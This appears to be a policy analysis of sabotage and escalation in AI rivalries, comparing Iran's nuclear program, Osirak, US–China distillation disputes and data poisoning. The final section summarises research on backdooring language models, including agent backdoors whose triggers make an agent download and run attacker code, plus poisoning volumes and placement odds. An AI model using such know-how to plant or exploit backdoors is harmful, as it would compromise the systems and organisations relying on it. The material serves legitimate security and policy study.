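The killing of scientists seems to have provoked more violence. Assassins killed four Iranians connected with the nuclear program between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. In February 2012 a bomb in New Delhi wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If both accusations are right, Iran responded in kind to both sabotage and assassination. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI should therefore expect a more violent response to killing an engineer than to spoiling a training run.

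### From sabotage to war

One American aim of the sabotage was reportedly to give Israel an alternative to bombing Natanz. Israel held off, and in 2015 Iran agreed with world powers to limit enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article published that year in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that Stuxnet did not push the two sides to negotiate, but that there are strong reasons to believe the delay it caused gave diplomats time to reach a deal.

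The United States left the agreement in 2018, and a year later Iran announced that it would begin to back away too. Sabotage resumed soon afterward.

| Date | Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge production plant at Natanz | Blames Israel and plans a replacement inside a mountain |
| November 2020 | Gunfire kills the senior nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Passes a law requiring higher enrichment and threatening to curb inspections |
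| April 2021 | A blackout hits Natanz, probably the work of Israel | Begins enriching to 60 percent five days later |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Fires missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| From February 2026 | Israel and the United States attack Iran's leaders and armed forces, and later more nuclear sites | Fires missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states, where it also hits cloud data centers |

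The 2021 blackout is the clearest case of sabotage that backfired. In Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, David Albright explains that centrifuges have to slow down gradually, so a sudden loss of both main and backup power would have destroyed some of them. But AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* shows Iran enriching to 60 percent, its highest level yet, within the week. Iran's president presented this as a response to the attack. Sabotage was probably not the only cause, since Iran may also have wanted leverage in the talks on reviving the 2015 agreement, which had begun ten days earlier.

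By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at this level, from which it could quickly make weapons-grade material. Sabotage had destroyed some of its centrifuges, and Iran had responded by using the rest to enrich uranium to this more dangerous level. The stockpile then became one of the main arguments for bombing Iran.

The airstrikes did far more damage than the malware. Before the strikes, US intelligence estimated that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb; afterward, it estimated nine to 12 months, Stezhensky reports in *U.S. strikes leave Iran’s nuclear timeline largely intact, intelligence finds*. In an interview with Iran International, Albright estimated that Iran would need at least a year, and he thought an attempt would be much less certain to succeed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that advocates a hard line on Iran, argues in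 *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the strikes achieved more than diplomacy ever had, noting that Iran had no working enrichment plant for the first time since 2006.

That is a real achievement, but it also meant losing track of what Iran still has. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not returned to the bombed sites, and the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency doesn't know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

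The war of 2026 added little to the delay. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May that, after two months of fighting, US intelligence saw no change in the time Iran would need to build a bomb, though President Trump had launched the war partly to prevent one. Most of the attacks were aimed at conventional forces, although Israel also hit significant nuclear sites. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) adds that Iran kept its expertise and probably some centrifuges, which no bombing campaign could reliably find. In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. By late November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

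Sabotage therefore postponed the use of force at best. Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the first bombs on Natanz, but sabotage doesn't explain the whole delay, because the 2015 agreement limited the program for several of those years. The sequence doesn't prove that sabotage caused the war either, since the collapse of the agreement and the regional fighting that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023 also pushed the two sides toward it.

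Iran's reactions depended heavily on what the attackers seemed to want. After the United States bombed three nuclear sites in 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at a single American base, and a ceasefire took effect the next day. The opening strikes of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and did not target nuclear sites. Iran attacked countries across the Gulf within hours. It reacted more strongly to a threat to the regime than to the bombing of its most important technology project. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that strikes on technology can stay limited, but less so if a government comes to see its AI program as essential to its survival.

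### Osirak

Iraq went through a similar sequence much faster. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-designed reactor near Baghdad. According to a HuffPost article, Israel bombed it after diplomacy, sabotage and assassination had failed to stop construction. For many years Israelis and Americans cited the raid as proof that a single clean strike could end a nuclear program.

Historians have since made it much harder to believe that the raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor succeeded. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that it substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for one. Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein started a well-funded weapons program and hid it from international inspectors, according to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?*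 (2012). The article quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks the attack may have sped up Iraq's efforts.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed conclusion. The raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. The new program was badly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

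Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israel's military intelligence, defends the contrary reading by arguing that Iraq never fully resumed its program. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found the program larger and closer to a bomb than they had expected. The critics have the better evidence on this point. Yadlin's side can still reply that Iraq never got a bomb, but the 1991 war and the inspections after it deserve much of the credit for that.

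The deeper disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. If Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid delayed him by closing off one route. If he was undecided, the raid helped persuade him to seek one. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the attack supports the second view, though Saddam might well have started one later, given his ambitions.

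Osirak also shows that an attack can leave the attacker knowing less about a rival's program. French technicians and international inspectors could see the reactor, but the program that replaced it went largely undetected for a decade. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a summary of research on such strikes, warns that they can drive a program underground and create a false sense of security. Iran's missing uranium suggests that the problem persists.

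### What larger studies find

Two countries are a small sample, and there are few other cases. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts somewhat more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. To learn what leads to such attacks, Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* compares all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities with those in which a state seriously considered it but did not.

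The study found no sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States attacked when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they accepted serious consequences for doing so. If the same is true of AI, threats of retaliation might not protect data centers from a government that was frightened enough of a rival's AI.

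A good reason not to apply it so directly is that most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the threatened retaliation that failed to deter attacks was mostly conventional. China is the more relevant case. The United States considered attacking its nuclear program before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered doing so in 1969, when China already had a few bombs, but neither attacked. Two decisions can't establish a rule, but they are closer to a confrontation between today's leading AI powers than the bombing of Iraq is.

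It is even harder to measure whether attacks work. Governments choose to attack the programs that worry them most, and those are likely to have determined leaders and plenty of money. If attacked programs later advanced faster than others, the attacks might have spurred them on, or they might have been stronger from the start. A dozen or so cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

### How an AI project differs

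Iran's enrichment program belonged to the state and had only three plants known to be operating in June 2025, and the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of them. Private companies do most leading AI work, often in several data centers at once and sometimes in other countries. An attack could interrupt services for hospitals, banks and foreign customers that use the same data centers, which would bring more parties into the dispute. The owner could also move some of the work elsewhere. But large data centers are usually above ground, so they are much easier to destroy than a plant inside a mountain.

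Attackers would also have one less reason to hesitate, since striking a data center doesn't risk releasing radiation, as strikes on or near nuclear sites do. In March 2026 a strike destroyed a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant, and in April a projectile fragment killed a worker there, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026).

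Model weights, an AI project's most valuable product, are easier to preserve than enriched uranium. Iran kept most of its uranium enriched to 60 percent in canisters roughly the size of a scuba tank, which it could move and hide but not duplicate. A company can copy its weights to another site before an attack and lose none of its finished models. Destroying the company's chips would limit how widely it could use those models and delay the next ones. Its researchers would still know how to build models, just as Iran's surviving scientists still know how to enrich uranium.

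Outsiders would find it much harder to judge when to attack an AI program than a nuclear one. For years inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and measure how close its enrichment was to the weapons-grade level of 90 percent. There is no agreed threshold for dangerous AI, and no international agency inspects training runs. A rival would have to rely on spies, public releases and guesses based on electricity use. Experts disagreed about how much Stuxnet had delayed a plant that inspectors visited regularly, and an attacker would probably know even less about the effect of corrupting a secret training run. It might then attack again unnecessarily, or wrongly believe that it was safe.

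AI also progresses faster than Iran's nuclear program did. Iran announced in 2006 that it would restart enrichment and reached 60 percent 15 years later, while AI developers can make large advances within months. A six-month delay may matter little to a program that takes decades, but it could put a leading AI company behind a close rival. Sabotage might therefore be more tempting against AI than it was against Iran. The attacker would also have to repeat it more often, risking discovery each time, and there would be less time for talks between attacks. The talks with Iran took three years, from the first secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in 2012 to the agreement of 2015.

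The greatest difference between Iran's case and an AI race is how the victim can retaliate. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not seriously damage the American mainland, so when sabotage failed to stop its program, the United States and Israel could bomb it and survive the consequences. The most likely targets in an AI race are American and Chinese projects, and both governments have nuclear weapons. That may keep an attacker from going beyond covert sabotage, which would make an AI rivalry safer than the conflict with Iran. But if sabotage failed, the attacker would have to either accept the rival's AI or risk a nuclear war to destroy it.

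## The dispute over Chinese copying of American AI models

American officials accuse Chinese companies of having copied American models since at least late 2024. If copying counts as an attack, it is the only kind publicly known to be under way between the two leading AI powers in peacetime. The two countries' reactions to it are more direct evidence about an AI rivalry than the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges. But they are reactions to a fairly mild act, because the owner can still use a model after it is copied.

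### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to turn a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. A developer puts many questions to the large model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller student model to imitate its answers. Originally, the student learned the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that the term now also covers training on another model's written answers or reasoning, and using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's work. These methods need little more than the output a paying customer can see.

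Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling a rival's requires bulk access to it, which American companies try to prevent. Anthropic, for example, does not sell its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese labs get around this through proxy services that resell access from networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request usually looks harmless, so Anthropic searches for patterns, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

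In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven labs based in China. Some labs bought saved conversations from resellers. Others secretly forwarded their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Operators linked to the technology group Alibaba ran the largest campaign, according to a news report on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

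Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its account data, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar efforts. Anthropic's attributions are also specific; it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, for example. The more serious disagreements are about whether the distillation was wrong and how much it helped.

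### How it differs from theft

Stealing the weights would give a rival the complete model, perhaps one that its developer had never released. Distillation gives the rival only an imitation of the abilities it asked the model about. The rival also needs its own model to train and the chips to train it on, and it has to collect new answers whenever the leading developer improves its model.

Distillation is probably not theft under current American law. Sokhansanj points out that an AI system cannot be an author, so developers have no general copyright in what their models write. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. Developers have a stronger legal case against the fraud that accompanies distillation. A lab that uses false identities to regain access after a company has cut it off may be violating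 the US law against computer hacking.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer, is an example of ordinary trade-secret theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

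The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, and some contained chip designs. This information could help a company build its own systems for training models, which is slower than distilling a finished model but could be useful for longer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August a federal judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on that point, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, MLex's *Former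 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Prosecutors had shown that Ding cited China's national AI policies to investors and applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's city government, but the judge did not find enough evidence to tie the theft to the state. A Chinese national who steals technology and has a Chinese start-up is not necessarily acting for the Chinese government, and that distinction matters when Washington decides whether to respond against a company or a government.

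### The accusations of 2026

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist". Moonshot had released a powerful model, Kimi K3, the week before. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to build K3.

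Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

Xian's timeline is good evidence that Moonshot didn't build K3 out of Fable, because training such a large model takes much longer than two weeks. Fable could still have played a smaller role, since developers refine a model after the main training run, and this stage can be short enough for a lab to add a rival's answers in the last days. Anthropic's September report also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos, its more restricted line, so somebody apparently tried to distill Fable.

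That month the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (which handles US civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI extended the accusation to much of the Chinese industry in a joint advisory. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, in millions of exchanges with American models. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable to train K3.

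The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but the error weakens confidence in the details of the agencies' account.

The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". This wording suggests that Beijing probably knew what the companies were doing, but not that it ordered them to do it. A government that tolerates copying by its companies bears some responsibility, but less than one whose spies break into a laboratory.

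In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees were also worried about American businesses' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their chairmen compared these models to the Huawei telecom equipment that Congress paid billions of dollars to remove.

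### China's defense and the value of copying

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. It says that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use, and that American companies distill Chinese models too. It accuses Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

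Part of this defense is sound. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. American developers have also used other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries.

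But the defense applies better to the technique than to the means of access. Musk's testimony doesn't excuse thousands of false accounts, some of which proxy services opened with stolen credit cards, according to Anthropic. The ministry has said little about this in its replies.

It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, one of China's most powerful developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, against 13 million for MiniMax. This suggests that heavy distillation isn't necessary for success, but it isn't conclusive, because a modest number of examples can matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek reported using only about 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning stage of R1. It may also have taken more from other American companies.

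The House report contains a better reason for doubt. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released an open-weight model that could reportedly build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public five months earlier because it was too dangerous, and has seen no attempt to distill it. Zhipu may have learned a lot from weaker American models, as the September advisory alleges. But it apparently matched Mythos Preview at building these tools without copying it, so Chinese developers must be able to do a good deal on their own.

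### From blocked accounts to sanctions

The first responses were technical. Anthropic built tools to detect distillation, tightened its checks on new accounts and shared information with other developers. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum about "industrial-scale campaigns" and a House committee advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions to deter model theft. The confrontation with Beijing intensified in July.

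| Month in 2026 | American step | Reply of China's Commerce Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| July | Officials accuse Moonshot and threaten Chinese AI companies with sanctions | Promises "all necessary measures" if the US substantially harms China's interests |
| September | Three agencies publish the advisory | Threatens "resolute countermeasures" if the US uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and offers talks |
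| October | The government publishes a ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies and sanctions five entities linked to Ding | Demands that the US revoke the measures, again promises "all necessary measures", and calls for use of the two countries' AI dialogue |

*Dangerous Thresholds* counts a dispute as escalating if at least one side thinks the other has crossed a significant threshold. This one probably qualifies, because a disagreement over companies' terms of service became a matter for intelligence agencies within months and spread into government purchasing and finance. The American steps were deliberate, mostly widened the dispute, and used only legal or economic pressure. There is no public sign that either government has responded to the copying with sabotage or force.

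The measures were also mild. The DeepSeek ban covers 102 agencies, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public indication that any of them had been using DeepSeek in operational systems. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in Ding's company, a Beijing investment firm and three related entities, or buying significant amounts of their debt. They do not apply to any of the six companies in the advisory.

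Washington also avoided presenting either measure as punishment for distillation, justifying the ban by the risk that federal data would reach China and the sanctions by Ding's thefts. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order behind the ban to late July, before the advisory. Whether or not the Americans intended it, this framing let Beijing protest without having to carry out its September threat. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry denounces both measures but announces no specific countermeasure.

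Business ties give both sides another reason for restraint. *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Global Times article, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The newspaper belongs to China's ruling party and has an interest in publicizing such appeals, but the House investigation also found that American companies use the models widely. That use gives Beijing leverage, and the committees' chairmen mention reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

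The dispute could have more serious consequences if it affects export controls on chips. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, since a lab needs advanced chips both to train models and to extract answers on a large scale. The argument is reasonable but convenient for a company that has long supported those controls. Anthropic can attribute any improvement in Chinese models to copying and any lack of improvement to the controls. Zhipu made its recent progress while already on the Commerce Department's export blacklist.

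The dispute has not visibly ended talks about AI. The two countries' leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, and the Commerce Ministry was still appealing to it in October. That appeal may not mean much, because a government can call for dialogue without committing to anything. The accusations could make agreements harder to reach, since American negotiators who believe Chinese companies evade every restriction will want stricter verification. But they also give the two governments a concrete problem to discuss.

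One American response comes closer to an attack on China's AI. The advisory recommends that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which means secretly giving a rival answers that are less useful as training data. The stated purpose is only to reduce the benefit of copying, and a lab that obtains answers by fraud has little right to expect good ones. Still, a Chinese developer that found strange errors in its model could not easily tell whether they came from worse answers or from deliberately planted flaws. If the model had military uses, the Chinese government might assume the flaws were planted.

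### Whether copying makes the rivalry more stable

Theft arguably stabilizes an AI race. Governments most fear that a rival will get far enough ahead to dominate them. If followers can copy the leader, such a lead is less likely, and the followers have less reason to sabotage the leader's data centers. A country whose companies learn from American models would also lose something by destroying them. Some proposals for deterring AI races rest on a related idea, that rivals need to see each other's projects.

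Distillation can't close the gap entirely if the leader uses its models privately before releasing them, because the follower can't query a model it has no access to. Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for three months, and the follower needs another six months after release to match it. The follower is then nine months behind. If distillation cuts the six months to two, the gap falls to five months. The leader could restore the nine-month gap by holding its models back for four more months.

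This is a real weakness in the argument. A decisive lead would most likely come from models that a developer keeps for its own use, perhaps to speed up its research, and distillation does not copy those. Stealing the weights could reduce both *h* and *c* if the thief had enough chips to run the model. Weight theft would therefore do the most to equalize the two countries, but the American government would also take it much more seriously than distillation.

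The opposing argument is that a leader that can't keep secrets will behave more dangerously. It might race faster because each advantage expires sooner. In theory, copying could also slow the race, since a company has less reason to spend billions on a model that its competitors will soon match. American politicians have so far favored racing faster. The House committees' first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative to China's cheap open models, and another is to penalize illicit extraction.

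The leader might also restrict access to its models, and tighter account checks and the sharing of intelligence about distillers are good evidence of this. Restricting access is a sensible defense, but if it succeeds, the remaining way to copy a leading model is to break in and steal the weights. A government that discovered a break-in during a crisis might take it for the start of sabotage, which nobody would do with a fake customer account. Blocking distillation could therefore push rivals from a nuisance toward a more dangerous way of copying, though there is no public sign yet that it has.

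The last possibility is that the leader turns to sabotage once it gives up on secrecy. Nothing the American government has published in this dispute suggests this, although the House report has a classified annex. Sabotage would also be a poor remedy for copying that has already happened. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so an attack on the company's data centers could only delay its next model.

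As long as copying is limited to distillation, it probably makes a war over AI slightly less likely. It gives the follower an easy alternative to sabotage, and the leader has responded with little more than blocking, accusations and modest sanctions.

The greater risk is that American officials may believe copying explains most of China's progress, and so expect better defenses to restore a comfortable lead. Judging by the Zhipu model, those defenses may not do so. Officials would then have to accept a close competitor or try stronger measures than blocking copying.

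## Poisoned data and corrupted training runs

A stronger measure would be to secretly corrupt a rival's model. An attacker could plant harmful text where the rival gathers its training data, or recruit an employee to tamper with a training run. Whether this would stabilize a rivalry or escalate it depends on how well such attacks work and how a government responds when it suspects sabotage but can't prove it.

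The attacker's aim also matters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes making a model generally worse from making it serve the attacker. A generally worse model will do badly on routine tests, so its developer will notice, though perhaps without learning why. A model with a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, can pass those tests.

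### What the experiments show

The best-known experiment, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

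The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared; it did not make it leak secrets or write faulty code. Without the trigger, the model wrote normally. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a related test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

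A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested something much closer to a weapon. They poisoned the data for the main training run, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. When the finished agent encountered its trigger, it could issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The trigger was either a string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent or ordinary text that would already be on the target organization's machines. The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

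| Size of model | Trigger already on the target's machines | Trigger the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7 percent | 10.5 percent |

The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, which is a bad sign for the leading ones. But the leading models are far larger than any that Hu and colleagues could afford to train, and their developers use additional training stages that the experiment left out.

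The attack also needed about 500,000 poisoned documents to produce the results in the table, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for the gibberish attack. With only 2,500 documents, the largest agent responded to the supplied trigger on 1.4 percent of requests, and that figure comes from a single run.

Getting the documents into a training set is a further obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text an outsider posts on other people's web pages has about a 0.13 percent chance of getting in. That figure is the product of the chances that a page accepts the text, that the text survives collection, and that it passes the developer's filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents in the training set, and nearly 400 million to place 500,000.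 Automated posting could manage 190,000 pages, but 400 million would be hard to hide. The estimate comes from a simulation using one set of filters, and an attacker with its own websites might do better.

Later training may also remove what the attacker planted. Graf and colleagues gave their models a bias toward one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the largest kept less than 15 percent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferred answers switched off a backdoor from the previous training stage, but the same kind of training hardly affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents.

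Larger models lost more of a planted bias but were more likely to keep a backdoor. This may be because a general bias shows up often, which gives later training many chances to correct it, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears.

None of these experiments shows that poisoning could hold back a rival's AI project. The researchers wanted to plant hidden behaviors in models that otherwise worked well. A government that wanted to slow its rival down would have to make the models generally worse. The developer would probably notice, and could often go back to a copy saved before the damage, since developers routinely save copies during training.

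### Known cases

The best-known accusation of tampering with a training run is against Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with code in a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. Fortune (2024) reports that Chinese social media posts put the damage at up to $10 million and claimed that he attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

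Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that ByteDance rejected rumors of losses in the millions and said the tampering did not affect its official projects. The intern's dismissal and the lawsuit are facts, but the sabotage is ByteDance's allegation, and the more dramatic details are rumor. These reports contain no evidence of government involvement. But if the allegation is true, one junior employee with a grudge disrupted a project for weeks, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone in a better position.

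The clearest report of poisoned data in a commercial model also concerns a private individual. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it and let users bypass its safety rules as a result. The account traces back to an article Pliny co-wrote, so it deserves some caution.

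The largest campaign is the pro-Russian Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The French agency VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea, and the European Union sanctioned the company and its founder in July 2025. The Decoder reported that at least one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the suspicion that the articles are intended for machines.

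In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), wrote of the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot looks up while answering, though many people took the result as proof of poisoned training data.

Later tests also point to retrieval as the source. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. In about 70 percent of 128 answers, the models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites they had found by searching. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that Google's Gemini also cited a sanctioned outlet, for the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products. A company can fix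 this by blocking the sites from its chatbot's searches, but it might have to retrain a model that had learned the claims in training.

The evidence that the text has also entered training data is newer and thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the text in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on, and found signs that some models had absorbed it. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to influence certain models. According to UTS (2025), John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, boasted that his own websites had infected about 35 percent of the world's AI, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

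The Pravda network is a state-aligned campaign that very probably targets AI, but it spreads propaganda, and there is no public sign that it has disabled a model or planted a backdoor. No state has been publicly proven to have corrupted another's leading models. Banerjee notes elsewhere that there are few public examples of states sabotaging each other's technology programs of any kind. One example, the CIA's Operation Merlin, somewhat resembles data poisoning. In 2000 it passed Iran deliberately flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon. The journalist James Risen later reported that the plans may have helped Iran, because the courier noticed errors in them and hinted at this to the Iranians. The CIA disputed his account.

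### How cheap poisoning really is

Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, leave data poisoning out of their model of national AI power and suggest adding it later. Help Net Security's summary of the model calls the contamination of a rival's training data "a low-cost method of sabotage", which readers could easily mistake for Clancy and Naugle's finding.

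Clancy and Naugle's model could not easily account for backdoors, because it measures a country's AI power by its computing capacity and its number of advanced AI models. A backdoor reduces neither, so a country whose AI models all had one would look as strong as before. The model would need some measure of how far a country can trust its AI. Clancy and Naugle do mention one indirect harm, that a developer who filters out suspect data has less left to train on.

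Planting text is easy, but making the attack work is harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe the poisoning of public data as "spray and pray", because the attacker doesn't know whether its text got past the filters or influenced the model as intended. The attacker can test a public model by entering the trigger, at the risk of leaving a record. It usually can't test models that the rival keeps secret, which might well be the ones it cares about most. An insider could target the attack much more precisely, but recruiting one takes time, and the insider might betray the attacker.

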